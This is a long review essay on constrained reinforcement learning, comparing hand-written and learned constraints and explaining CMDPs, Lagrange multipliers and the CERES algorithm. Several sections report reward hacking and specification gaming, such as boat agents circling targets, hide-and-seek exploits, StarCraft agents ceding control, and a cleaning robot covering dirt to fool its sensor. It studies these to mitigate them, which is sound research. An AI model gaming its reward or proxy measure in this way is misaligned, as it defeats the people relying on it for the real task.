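# Do reinforcement-learning agents that learn their constraints avoid the errors of hand-written ones?

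## What a constraint function is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behavior to increase the total reward. A constraint limits what the agent may do in pursuit of that reward. For example, a delivery robot should be quick but should not run into people. Engineers usually write constraints by hand, and if they write one wrongly, the agent can obey it exactly and still do harm. Some researchers therefore build agents that learn the constraint from their own failures, from demonstrations of safe behavior or from people's judgments. Learning may remove the designer's errors, or it may only move them into the signal that reports a failure, the data, the labels, or the function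 that the agent fits to them.

### Reward, cost and threshold

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent learns to maximize the total. Prohibitions are hard to express through reward alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and that will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but has to decide how much. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) notes that low penalties for collision can make a robot reckless, while high ones can discourage it from exploring, which is why the paper's CERES algorithm learns a constraint instead.

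The usual remedy is to add a cost function, which measures harm or risk at each step, and a threshold, d, which limits a policy's total expected cost. The designer can then limit harm or risk directly, without converting it into reward points. For a heating system, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), making comfort a constraint and minimizing energy use is more straightforward than combining both in one reward.

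A decision problem with both numbers is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) Write r(s, a) for the reward and c(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s. The task is to find the policy π that

maximizes R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, t is the step number, and the discount factor γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

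The commonest way to enforce the limit uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ ≥ 0 that joins the two totals into one expression:

R(π) − λ (C(π) − d).

Training changes the policy to raise this expression and changes λ to lower it. While the policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive, so λ rises and each unit of cost lowers the score more. Once the cost drops below d, λ falls back towards zero and reward dominates again. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works in principle. The most damaging λ is infinite for a policy over the limit and zero for a policy within it, so only policies within the limit can score well. In practice, λ moves in small steps and lags behind. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces violations during training to λ's oscillation and overshoot. Because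 λ never alters c or d, even a multiplier that worked perfectly would enforce a wrong cost function if the designer supplied one.

The E in the constraint means that it limits only the average cost over runs. Suppose that the limit d is 1, a crash has a cost of 100, and discounting is negligible. A policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred and incurs no cost in the rest is exactly at the limit. Sootla and colleagues object that a car that keeps its lane only on average may still cause a catastrophe, and that a 0.99 chance of landing a plane safely may not be enough. The alternative is a rule that must hold at every step of every run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways to write a constraint, some of which bound an average while others must hold with probability one. Policies that satisfy the stricter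 kind usually earn less reward.

The two kinds of constraint are equivalent when costs cannot be negative and the threshold is zero, because the average cost can then be zero only if every cost is zero. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) try to learn absolute constraints. However, their learned function outputs values strictly between 0 and 1, so every action has some cost and no policy could satisfy a limit of exactly zero. They instead train with a very small positive limit, which gives the learned prohibition a small tolerance.

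### The choices behind a constraint

Much of the work on learned constraints is model-free, meaning that the agent learns from observed outcomes without building or receiving a model of how its surroundings respond to actions. (*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that Lagrangian methods dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning.) A model-free robot, for example, has no formula for its braking distance. It can learn the distance by trial, which may involve crashes, or rely on a constraint that someone wrote with that distance in mind.

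Any constraint, written or learned, depends on several choices, each of which can go wrong separately. One is what the agent observes. The cost c(s, a) can depend only on what s contains, so if the state includes a robot's position but not its speed, no cost function can express a stopping distance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) makes the more general point that a sum of per-step costs may be unable to represent the safety requirement when the state description is incomplete.

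Someone has to decide what counts as harm. The constraints in *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated test environments, are a fair sample of what designers write. *CRAX* records a violation when the agent hits an obstacle, enters a hazard region, exceeds a speed limit, rises above a set height, touches the ground with a restricted limb, or leaves a permitted region. Only the collision is a harm in the ordinary sense, while the speed limit, for example, is a designer's guess about what leads to harm.

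The CMDP formula sums harm over time, which is a largely implicit choice about how harm accumulates. Ten unsafe steps in a row and ten scattered ones have the same undiscounted total, although a machine that stays in danger for ten steps may be in much worse trouble. For this reason, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. Discounting also distorts the sum, because with γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of a crash at the start.

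The threshold is the amount allowed, and it can be surprisingly high. In the Safety Gym experiments of *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each unsafe step counts as 1 and the threshold is 20, so (again ignoring discounting) an agent may average 20 unsafe steps per run and still count as safe. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the constraint function may be a yes-or-no signal or a continuous function of the distance to the boundary. In the standard CMDP, the function can depend only on the current state and action, so it can't express "no more than thirty seconds on the hot plate" unless the state includes a clock.

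Learning a constraint automates only some of these choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) infers both the cost function and the threshold from people's comparisons and safety labels. Anwar and colleagues fix the threshold and learn which actions are forbidden in which states. Neither algorithm determines what the agent observes.

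### Four different failures

A consequence error is a mistake about which states or actions lead to an outcome that the designer has correctly named as unacceptable. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate (v²/2a), or 1 m. The designer is right that the robot shouldn't hit the wall, but has written the rule "stay 0.5 m from the wall". If the robot is 0.6 m away and still moving at full speed, it complies with the rule but can no longer avoid the crash. Even braking as hard as it can, it reaches the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

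Even if the designer corrects the distance, the robot can smash a vase on the floor in its path without violating a rule that mentions only the wall. This is a harm-definition error, a mistake about which outcomes are unacceptable. A more accurate model of the robot's motion would not fix it, because the rule doesn't prohibit breaking the vase. Both mistakes are specification errors, because what the designer asked for differs from what was wanted.

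How much damage the half-meter rule does depends on how far ahead the algorithm looks. A robot that applied the rule to all its future positions would start braking at 1.5 m and never come near the wall, but one that checks only its present position will crash. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect with a simulated car that approaches an obstacle and can brake at 10 m/s². The controller plans in steps of a tenth of a second and must keep the car's distance from the obstacle above zero for the next n steps. When n is small, the car crashes from some positions where it could still have stopped. When n is ten, so that the controller looks one second ahead, the car stays safe from nearly every position where that is physically possible.

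They also tested a hand-written rule that the distance must be at least k times the square of the speed. The correct k for this car is 0.05. With k set to 0.5, the rule requires ten times the real stopping distance, so the car slows down immediately from positions where it could have held its speed for a while. A consequence error can therefore also make the agent too cautious, which reduces performance but harms nobody.

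Learning a constraint introduces another kind of error. Suppose the robot estimates a stopping distance from a record of crashes and near misses and arrives at 0.8 m. The missing 0.2 m is an estimation error, a difference between the learned constraint and the one it is meant to recover. A constraint with no estimation error can still have a harm-definition error if the labels it was learned from contain one. For example, if the people who label the robot's runs as safe or unsafe never think to mark a broken vase, the robot can reproduce their labels exactly and go on breaking vases.

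Finally, an agent may violate a constraint that is correct. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, trained five algorithms on a similar braking task, in which the constraint was that the car must not reach the obstacle, and tested each from the same 15 starting positions. After 1,600 training updates, three established methods (PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP) each still violated the constraint from at least one start. A fourth, CPO, was safe from every start, but its driving cost was on average 39% above the optimum. The fifth, their own method, was also safe, and its driving cost was within about 1% of the optimum. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify one cause of such failures. The agent underestimates future cost, so it takes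 risks that the given cost function, correctly added up, would forbid. Longer training does not always fix the problem. In the Safety Gym experiments of *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, two standard constrained methods exceeded the threshold even after their policies had settled.

A raw count of violations is weak evidence of whether a constraint was well chosen, because an agent with a poor constraint and a good optimizer may produce the same number of violations as an agent with a good constraint and a poor optimizer.

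### Two answers

One reason to learn constraints is that designers leave many of them out. Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer who remembers to protect the vase may still overlook the electrical socket the robot could short out or the walls it could damage, and that penalizing every possible disruption may not be feasible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that people also expect a robot, without being told, to avoid scratching furniture or bumping into humans. Li and colleagues consider it too expensive and impractical to construct constraints that accurately reflect every safety requirement, even with dedicated engineering.

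Anwar and colleagues use a cartoon to illustrate what learning might add. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the shortest route crosses the lower of two bridges. In the real world a lion occupies that bridge, but the agent's training simulator contains no lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, which is longer. An agent that sees the expert give up reward can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge and avoid it, even though nobody wrote a rule about lions.

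A robot can likewise learn from its own crashes, without any formula, that half a meter from the wall is too little at 2 m/s. Demonstrations may teach it more. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) find in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraints inferred from safe demonstrations identify the states from which failure has become inevitable, which the half-meter rule left out. If the demonstrator also steered around the vase, the agent may learn to avoid it too.

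A learned constraint can still be wrong because of the information it was learned from. A robot that learns from crashes needs a signal that a crash has happened, perhaps from a bump sensor that a person chose. If a falling vase does not trip the sensor, the robot learns nothing about vases, however many it breaks. A demonstration in an empty room contains no information about vases either. If an expert takes the upper bridge for the view, the agent learns to avoid the lower bridge even though it is safe. *Recovery RL* (2020) also notes that an agent that explores to learn constraints has to violate them a good deal first.

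A learned constraint function can be wrong even when the people comparing runs judge them correctly. Li and colleagues examine the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons between pairs of runs into numerical costs. The model is designed to rank runs correctly, but a CMDP limits the average cost, which depends on the size of each cost. Suppose that five runs have true costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, which average 10. A learned function that assigns them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but gives an average of 3. With a threshold of 5, the agent would accept a policy that it should reject. Li and colleagues argue that real costs are often skewed this way because one violation leads to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger a moment later. They propose a correction that may fix this error, which the designer of a hand-written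 rule would not face.

The dispute is therefore mostly about which errors learning can correct. Crashes, demonstrations and labels all provide information about consequences, and an agent with enough of them could plausibly learn the right stopping distance. It is much more doubtful that the agent could discover a harm that nobody flagged, demonstrated or labeled. A fair comparison also has to hold the written rule to the same standard as the learned one. A learned constraint is worth having if it is less wrong than what a designer would have written and the number of failures, demonstrations or labels needed to learn it is acceptable.

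## Recorded and staged failures of hand-written objectives and constraints

Researchers have swapped stories about failed specifications for decades, mostly without writing them down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them, from several branches of machine learning, including language models. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. Some are successes, such as a winning move in the board game Go that broke with expert convention, but many are cases of reward hacking, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The collection sorts these cases by what the designers got wrong. In some, the reward function is flawed, and the agent scores well through behavior that the rules allow but that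 misses the goal. In others, the reward is reasonable, but the environment lacks a constraint that the designers took for granted.

### A flawed reward or a missing constraint

Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on a flawed reward in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

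In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the reward was sensible, but the agents exploited flaws in the environment. One team earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding them. An early version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a movable wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it, but these fixes addressed only that behavior, and the agents later found other flaws. Hiders pushed ramps out through the new walls by hitting a corner at the right angle. Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

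Many cases could be classed as either a flawed reward or a missing constraint. Researchers trained agents to command small armies in the game StarCraft II, and the agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, so that the game's built-in program took over and fought competently for them. The reward rose, and the researchers thought that training was going well. They later changed the boundary so that the program no longer took over. Dharna and colleagues remark that the case would count as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving. A missing constraint and a missing penalty are often the same omission, labeled according to how it was fixed. Hand-written constraints can therefore fix many reward errors, but in all of these cases the designers saw the exploit first.

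The collection proves that such failures occur but can't show how often, since its editors chose cases for their surprise and nobody counted the specifications that worked.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) comes closer to counting such failures. Its researchers used language models to write reward functions for simulated robots, trained policies on them, and scored the policies with each benchmark's own reward. On the humanoid benchmark's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies reached more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The training might have been at fault, so the researchers also scripted two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward evidently doesn't distinguish walking from rocking. There were only two raters, both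 of them authors, although most people would probably agree with them that the hopping is unnatural.

A more worrying policy in the same study controlled a robot that scratches a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg. A limit on contact force would have prevented this, and a designer who thought of it could have written it in one line.

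### Side effects

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated side effects as a general problem because designers will not think of everything. They argued that an objective mentioning only one task implicitly gives no weight to anything else in the environment, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. Designers usually mean something closer to "do the task, subject to common-sense constraints". Nobody can list those constraints, so Amodei and colleagues considered whether one general rule against changing things could take their place.

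The proposed penalties all had problems. Penalizing the difference between the present state and the starting state would make the robot resist every change, including changes that other people make. Comparing the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another option is to penalize the robot's influence, which could be measured by empowerment, or how precisely the robot's actions determine its future state. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence. The penalty could also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

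"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposes learning the penalty for side effects from many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so knowledge about harm might transfer between them even when knowledge about the task does not. This early argument for learned constraints rests on a plausible guess about harms, not on an experiment.

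### Are constraints easier to write than rewards?

Some researchers accept that rewards go wrong and conclude that designers should write constraints instead. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) calls constraints a more natural way to state safety requirements, because the designer no longer has to balance encouragement against punishment. That balancing is common in practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described their reward design. All eight teams had written a weighted sum of terms and adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

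In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how badly hand-weighted penalties scale as rules are added. A simulated game character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first expressed each rule as a penalty in the reward, tried seven weights per rule, and trained one agent for every combination of weights. With only the marker rule, all seven agents obeyed it and many also navigated well. With two rules, two of 49 agents obeyed both and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 agents obeyed them all and did the task well.

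The researchers then turned the rules into constraints. Each cost function is 1 on a step when the behavior occurs and 0 otherwise, so the threshold is the share of steps on which the behavior may occur. The designer writes "in lava on at most 1% of steps", and training adjusts the weight through a Lagrange multiplier. Agents trained with any one of five such constraints learned both the rule and the task. With all five at once, the agent obeyed every rule but never learned to reach the goal. It learned to do both only after the researchers added a sixth constraint, that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Writing constraints also took some trial and error, though much less than searching through 343 combinations of weights.

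Roy and colleagues concede that cost functions of other forms could bring back unforeseen behavior, and that thresholds are hard to choose by intuition. Zhang and colleagues, for example, limited each simulated walking robot to half the speed that an unconstrained agent had reached after a million training steps. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but the limits have no connection to the speed at which a robot becomes dangerous.

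In the comparison, both designers also have the same list of concerns. A designer who uses constraints doesn't have to choose weights, so the advantage of constraints depends on how many harmful errors come from badly chosen weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) offer some evidence on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, trained agents on them, and scored the results with the intended reward.

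| Flaw in the reward | Example | Rewards tested | Led to low true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure or missing concern | average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | speed measured only near a merge | 1 | 1 |

A constraint could have dealt with the harmful error of weight, because a limit on lane changes needs no penalty. The other four harmful rewards measured the wrong thing, left something out or measured in the wrong place, and a cost function by the same designer would probably have shared the mistake. In the speed example, the agent controlled a few cars that had to merge onto a highway, and it learned to stop them on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then never had to slow down, so average speed rose while the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck. A perfectly enforced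 minimum average speed would have permitted this. Pan and colleagues chose the nine flaws themselves, so four in five is not an estimate of how designers err in general, but it does suggest that wrong weights are less dangerous than the other errors.

Their traffic agents also show that a designer could test a specification on a weak agent, see nothing wrong, and discover the problem only after training a better one. Agents with small neural networks merged normally under the flawed reward, and only those with larger networks stopped on the ramp. Four of the five harmful rewards produced a sudden change of this kind as the networks grew.

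Written constraints are also supposed to let people catch mistakes by reading them before training starts. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. The constraints governed a team in a capture-the-flag game on a grid and were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must hold and when. Each participant judged whether 30 constraints were valid. A constraint was valid if every plan that obeyed it would win, which meant avoiding the opponents and bringing the flag home. If a constraint was invalid, the participant had to say whether no plan could obey it or a plan could obey it and still lose.

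Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the constraints were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized valid constraints, but they also usually accepted constraints that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous error. They were almost equally confident in both cases. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference, while familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. The notation is hard, and a rule like "stay out of the lava" is surely easier to check, so the result doesn't measure how often designers write bad constraints. It does suggest that reviewers may well miss them.

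### A cost function written for known exploits

Adding a constraint also leaves the reward unchanged. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a wrong reward. The remaining option is to constrain the exploit itself, which one recent experiment does in an environment small enough to check by hand.

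In 2016, Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward for a room free of messes and so covers the messes up. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built that robot in simulation. It moves on a 5 × 5 grid in which four cells contain dirt and one is a disposal bin. It can step in four directions, vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time, empty it into the bin, or cover the dirt in its cell with a rug. A sensor supplies the proxy reward, which is the number of cells that are empty or covered. The true reward, which the robot never receives, is 1 for each unit of dirt it delivers to the bin. The sensor therefore reads 20 at the start and 24 at most, while the best possible true reward is 4.

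Osei first ran two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt it stood on and finished with no deliveries and a sensor reading of 24. The other always used the bin and averaged 3.6 deliveries and a reading of 23.9. The readings give almost no reason to prefer either policy, but covering dirt takes a single action, while a delivery requires the robot to find dirt, pick it up, carry it to the bin and empty it.

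A baseline agent then trained for 500 episodes of 40 steps, rewarded for changes in the sensor reading, with a small bonus for approaching dirt or the bin. Its final policy covered two cells and delivered nothing, for a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0.

The repair is a hand-written cost function:

costₜ = 1 if the robot covers dirt at step t, plus 1 if t is the last step and the robot is still carrying dirt.

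Training subtracts twice this cost from the reward. Covering a cell now brings +1 from the sensor and −2 from the penalty, so it is worse than leaving the dirt alone. The penalty has a fixed weight and no threshold, so strictly speaking it is not a CMDP constraint. After 800 episodes, the new agent's final policy also had a sensor reading of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

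The cost function may not explain all of the second agent's improvement, because that agent also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those recordings in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the baseline's level. Osei did not train an agent with the recordings and without the cost, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Both agents were trained and tested on a single fixed layout, and Osei does not claim that the repair would work on another layout without retraining.

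The more general result is an identity. Add up over an episode the changes in the sensor reading (proxy), the deliveries (true) and the costs (cost). Then, for any policy,

proxy = true + cost.

The proof follows each unit of dirt to the end of the episode:

| Fate of the dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
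| Left untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy column equals the sum of the other two, so the totals must match. Osei's proof lists only the first three fates, but the fourth adds nothing to either side. The robot can carry only one unit, so the penalty on the last step never misses any. The argument does not depend on where the dirt lies, so the identity holds for every layout. It also guarantees that if some mechanism stops the total cost from ever exceeding K, then true ≥ proxy − K in every episode, not just on average. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap.

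For the second agent, Osei reports a proxy total of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. The agent covered nothing, so the cost must come from a unit it picked up and never delivered, yet Osei describes the final policy as free of abandonment. One possible reason is that the agent's inputs do not include the step number, so it can't tell when the penalty is due. Discounting also weakens the penalty. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 or more steps away counts for less than the 1 gained at pickup. A smaller problem is that Osei gives the baseline's proxy total as 2, although its sensor reading rises from 20 to 23, a gain of 3. Neither problem affects the proof.

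The identity is exact because the cost function lists every way to satisfy the sensor without cleaning. Osei could make that list complete by building the world and choosing the robot's six actions. Suppose the robot had a seventh, and could push dirt behind the bin, where the sensor does not look. Each unit it hid there would add 1 to proxy and nothing to true or cost. With u such units, the identity becomes

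proxy = true + cost + u,

and the guarantee weakens to true ≥ proxy − K − u, where the designer does not know u. A robot that pushed all four units behind the bin would have a proxy total of 4 and a cost of 0. With K set to 0, the original guarantee would promise four deliveries, and there would be none. Training would also steer the robot towards the new trick, which earns as much as an honest delivery and could take fewer steps. Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson from their cases: retraining against known exploits does not reliably prevent unforeseen ones.

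Pushing dirt behind the bin would expose a consequence error, because the designer knew that hidden dirt was unacceptable but missed one of the actions that hide it. With a harm-definition error, the identity would still hold. For example, if the robot broke a vase on its way to the bin, the values of proxy, true and cost would all stay the same.

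## Algorithms that learn constraints from the agent's own failures

An agent that learns from its failures depends on a failure flag, the signal that reports them. The flag identifies the failure set, the states in which the failure has already happened. A useful constraint must also keep the agent out of the backward reachable tube, the states from which it can no longer avoid failure. For the robot that drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², the failure set is contact with the wall, and at full speed the tube is the last meter before the wall. The half-meter rule failed because its designer misjudged the tube. An algorithm that started from the flag and learned the tube from experience would remove this consequence error.

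CERES, a model-free algorithm that Pham and colleagues developed at IBM, tries to do this.

### Limits on actions

CERES does not add up costs over a run. It restricts the agent's choice of action at each step. A neural network, the constraint network, takes in the current state and outputs a matrix G and a vector h, and the agent may take an action x only if

G x ≤ h.

Each row of G, with the matching entry of h, defines one limit. If the action is a movement in a plane, a limit is a straight line with allowed movements on one side and forbidden ones on the other. If the action is a single number, such as the braking robot's acceleration, a limit can take the form x ≤ h. Far from the wall, h could equal the robot's greatest acceleration, so the limit would forbid nothing. One meter from the wall at full speed, h would have to be −2 m/s², which allows only full braking.

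The network learns from examples of good and bad actions. A good action should satisfy every limit, while a bad one should violate at least one. Write cᵢ = gᵢx − hᵢ, where gᵢ is row i of G, so that cᵢ is positive when x violates limit i. Training reduces a loss, which is

maxᵢ max(0, cᵢ) for a good action (its largest violation), and

minᵢ max(0, −cᵢ) for a bad action (the smallest margin by which it satisfies a limit).

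Suppose the limits are x₁ ≤ 0.05 and x₂ ≤ 0.08, and the agent moves by (0.09, 0.02). If the action was good, the loss is 0.04, and training loosens the limit on x₁. If it was bad, the loss is zero, because violating one limit is enough to forbid it. A bad action at (0.01, 0.02) would satisfy the limits by 0.04 and 0.06, so the loss would be 0.04, and training would tighten the nearer limit, on x₁.

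A network could bring this loss to zero by outputting only zeros, so Pham and colleagues fix the length of every row of G at 1. They also build the limits around a point that always satisfies them, so the limits never contradict each other. But this also means the network can't represent a state in which every action is bad.

When the policy proposes a forbidden action, CERES replaces it with the nearest allowed one, found by minimizing the squared distance between the two actions subject to Gx ≤ h. With the limits above, (0.09, 0.02) becomes (0.05, 0.02). The corrected action lies exactly on the limit, so if the learned limit is slightly too loose, the agent takes an unsafe action.

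### Examples from a human player

Pham and colleagues first tested the constraint network on examples supplied by a person. The agent had to reach a target in a square arena with a hole in the middle. A person steered it with a mouse for 500 runs, which produced 7,228 good actions. The researchers then generated 15,994 bad actions. They tried movements from the states the person had visited and kept those that led straight into the hole or over the edge. They also reversed the person's steps and labeled the reversed steps as bad. Later methods try to infer constraints from an expert's good actions alone.

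The reversal rule has little to do with safety, because an agent that has just moved safely from one place to another can nearly always move safely back. The reversed steps tend to lead away from the target, so a network that learns from them will forbid retreat as well as falling. If the researchers reversed every good step, reversals make up about 45% of the bad examples. Pham and colleagues say that their bad examples are attempts to fail the task, and that such rules work only because the environment is simple. Still, labelling reversed steps as bad is a harm-definition error, and it entered through the training data in an experiment where nobody wrote a constraint by hand.

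A reinforcement-learning agent earned more reward when the trained network corrected its actions than an unconstrained agent did, at the start and end of training. The researchers attribute the better start to avoided collisions. Some of the gain may also come from the ban on retreat, which pushes the agent towards the target.

### Sorting actions by trying to survive

In most tasks nobody can supply thousands of labeled actions, so the full CERES algorithm labels actions itself. It labels an action good if the agent could still survive for a set number of steps afterwards, called the survival horizon (nₛ), and bad if the agent would fail within that horizon whatever it did.

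Suppose the braking robot acts every tenth of a second and the horizon is 20 steps. It starts 5 m from the wall, drives at full speed, covers 0.2 m per step and crashes on step 25. Its last action was certainly bad. Its first four were good, because it survived 20 more steps after each of them. The 20 actions in between are uncertain, because the robot crashed within 20 steps of each but might still have avoided the crash by braking.

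CERES sorts the uncertain actions by putting the agent back into the states that followed them and running a second policy, the recovery policy, which ignores the task and tries only to survive. The recovery policy earns 1 for each step it survives and loses nₛ if it fails. If it survives to the horizon, CERES labels the action that led to its starting state as good, along with every earlier action in the run. If it doesn't survive to the horizon within a set number of attempts, nₐ, CERES labels that action as bad, along with every later one. CERES tests the middle of the uncertain stretch first, so each test halves what is left to search. A recovery policy that brakes hard would stop in time from 1.6 m and from 1.2 m but not from 0.8 m. After a few tests, CERES would therefore have located the edge of the tube to within 40 cm without being given the braking rate, and further runs would narrow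 it down.

The constraint network learns from the stored labeled actions and corrects the actions of the policy that is learning the task. The network is often wrong early in training, so Pham and colleagues apply its corrections with a probability equal to the share of labeled actions it currently classifies correctly.

The researchers compared CERES with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm without constraints, in an arena where the obstacles moved randomly between runs. The agent's sensors measured the distance to the nearest surface in eight directions. In half of the tests an action moved the agent directly, and in the other half it applied a force, so an agent at full speed could not stop at once. In some tests the policy received all the observations. In others it received only information about the agent and the target, while the constraint network still received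 the obstacle distances. The researchers report that the tasks were hard to solve with full observations, and that CERES made it possible to learn with the reduced ones, because the policy could handle navigation while the constraint network handled the obstacles.

This is weaker evidence about safety than it may appear, because the results consist of reward curves, with no count of violations. In the first arena, a failure cost 10 points and reaching the target earned 10, so an agent could raise its average by crashing less or by arriving more often. There is also no count of the recovery policy's crashes, although it has to fail nₐ times before CERES accepts that a state is lost. Pham and colleagues published their code, so somebody could still count both. (IBM archived the repository in July 2024, but it remains readable.)

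The experiments also include no hand-written constraint. A natural comparison would have been a method that three of the researchers had already built, which corrects actions in the same way but uses limits supplied by the designer. The results suggest that a learned constraint can help an agent learn its task, but the experiments don't test whether it is less wrong than one a designer would have written.

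### What the designer of CERES still chooses

The designer no longer writes down a stopping distance, but still has to choose the failure flag, survival horizon, number of recovery attempts, number and shape of the limits, and sensors. The designer also has to provide a way to return the agent to earlier states.

A horizon that is too short can reproduce the original mistake. Suppose the designer of the braking robot sets it to three steps. Under full braking the robot travels 0.51 m in that time, so from any distance beyond 0.51 m it survives to the horizon under the recovery policy, and CERES labels the action that led there as good. The learned constraint is then almost exactly the half-meter rule. A horizon of ten steps or more gives the correct constraint, because the robot needs one second to stop. The designer therefore has to know roughly how long stopping takes, but not the stopping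 distance at every speed. Overestimating does little harm here, since a horizon of 50 steps leaves more actions to test but puts the edge of the tube in the same place.

The recovery policy can cause the opposite error. If it survives, escape was possible, but if it fails, a better policy might have escaped. Suppose it has learned to brake at only 1 m/s². It then needs 2 m to stop, so it crashes every time from 1.6 m, and CERES labels a safe action as bad, along with all the later actions in that run. The constraint network learns to make the robot brake at 2 m, twice as early as necessary. More attempts help only if the recovery policy varies or improves between them. Every recovery policy is weak at the start of training, and the published algorithm never reconsiders a label.

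These labels make the agent too cautious. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider excessive caution a general weakness of methods with a recovery policy. They add that the task and recovery policies can conflict and leave the agent stuck near the edge of the safe region.

In some systems, a strict label is correct when the recovery policy is weak. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that check each proposed action and hand control to a backup policy if they reject it. An action is labelled safe only if that backup policy could recover after it. If the backup brakes weakly, 1.6 m really is too close, because no better policy will take over. In CERES the recovery policy never takes over, so its weakness makes the constraint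 stricter without making the agent safer. Mootz and colleagues also require the backup to end in a set of states where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still. A robot still rolling towards the wall after three steps would not meet this requirement. The requirement removes the danger of a short horizon, but someone has to specify the set of safe states.

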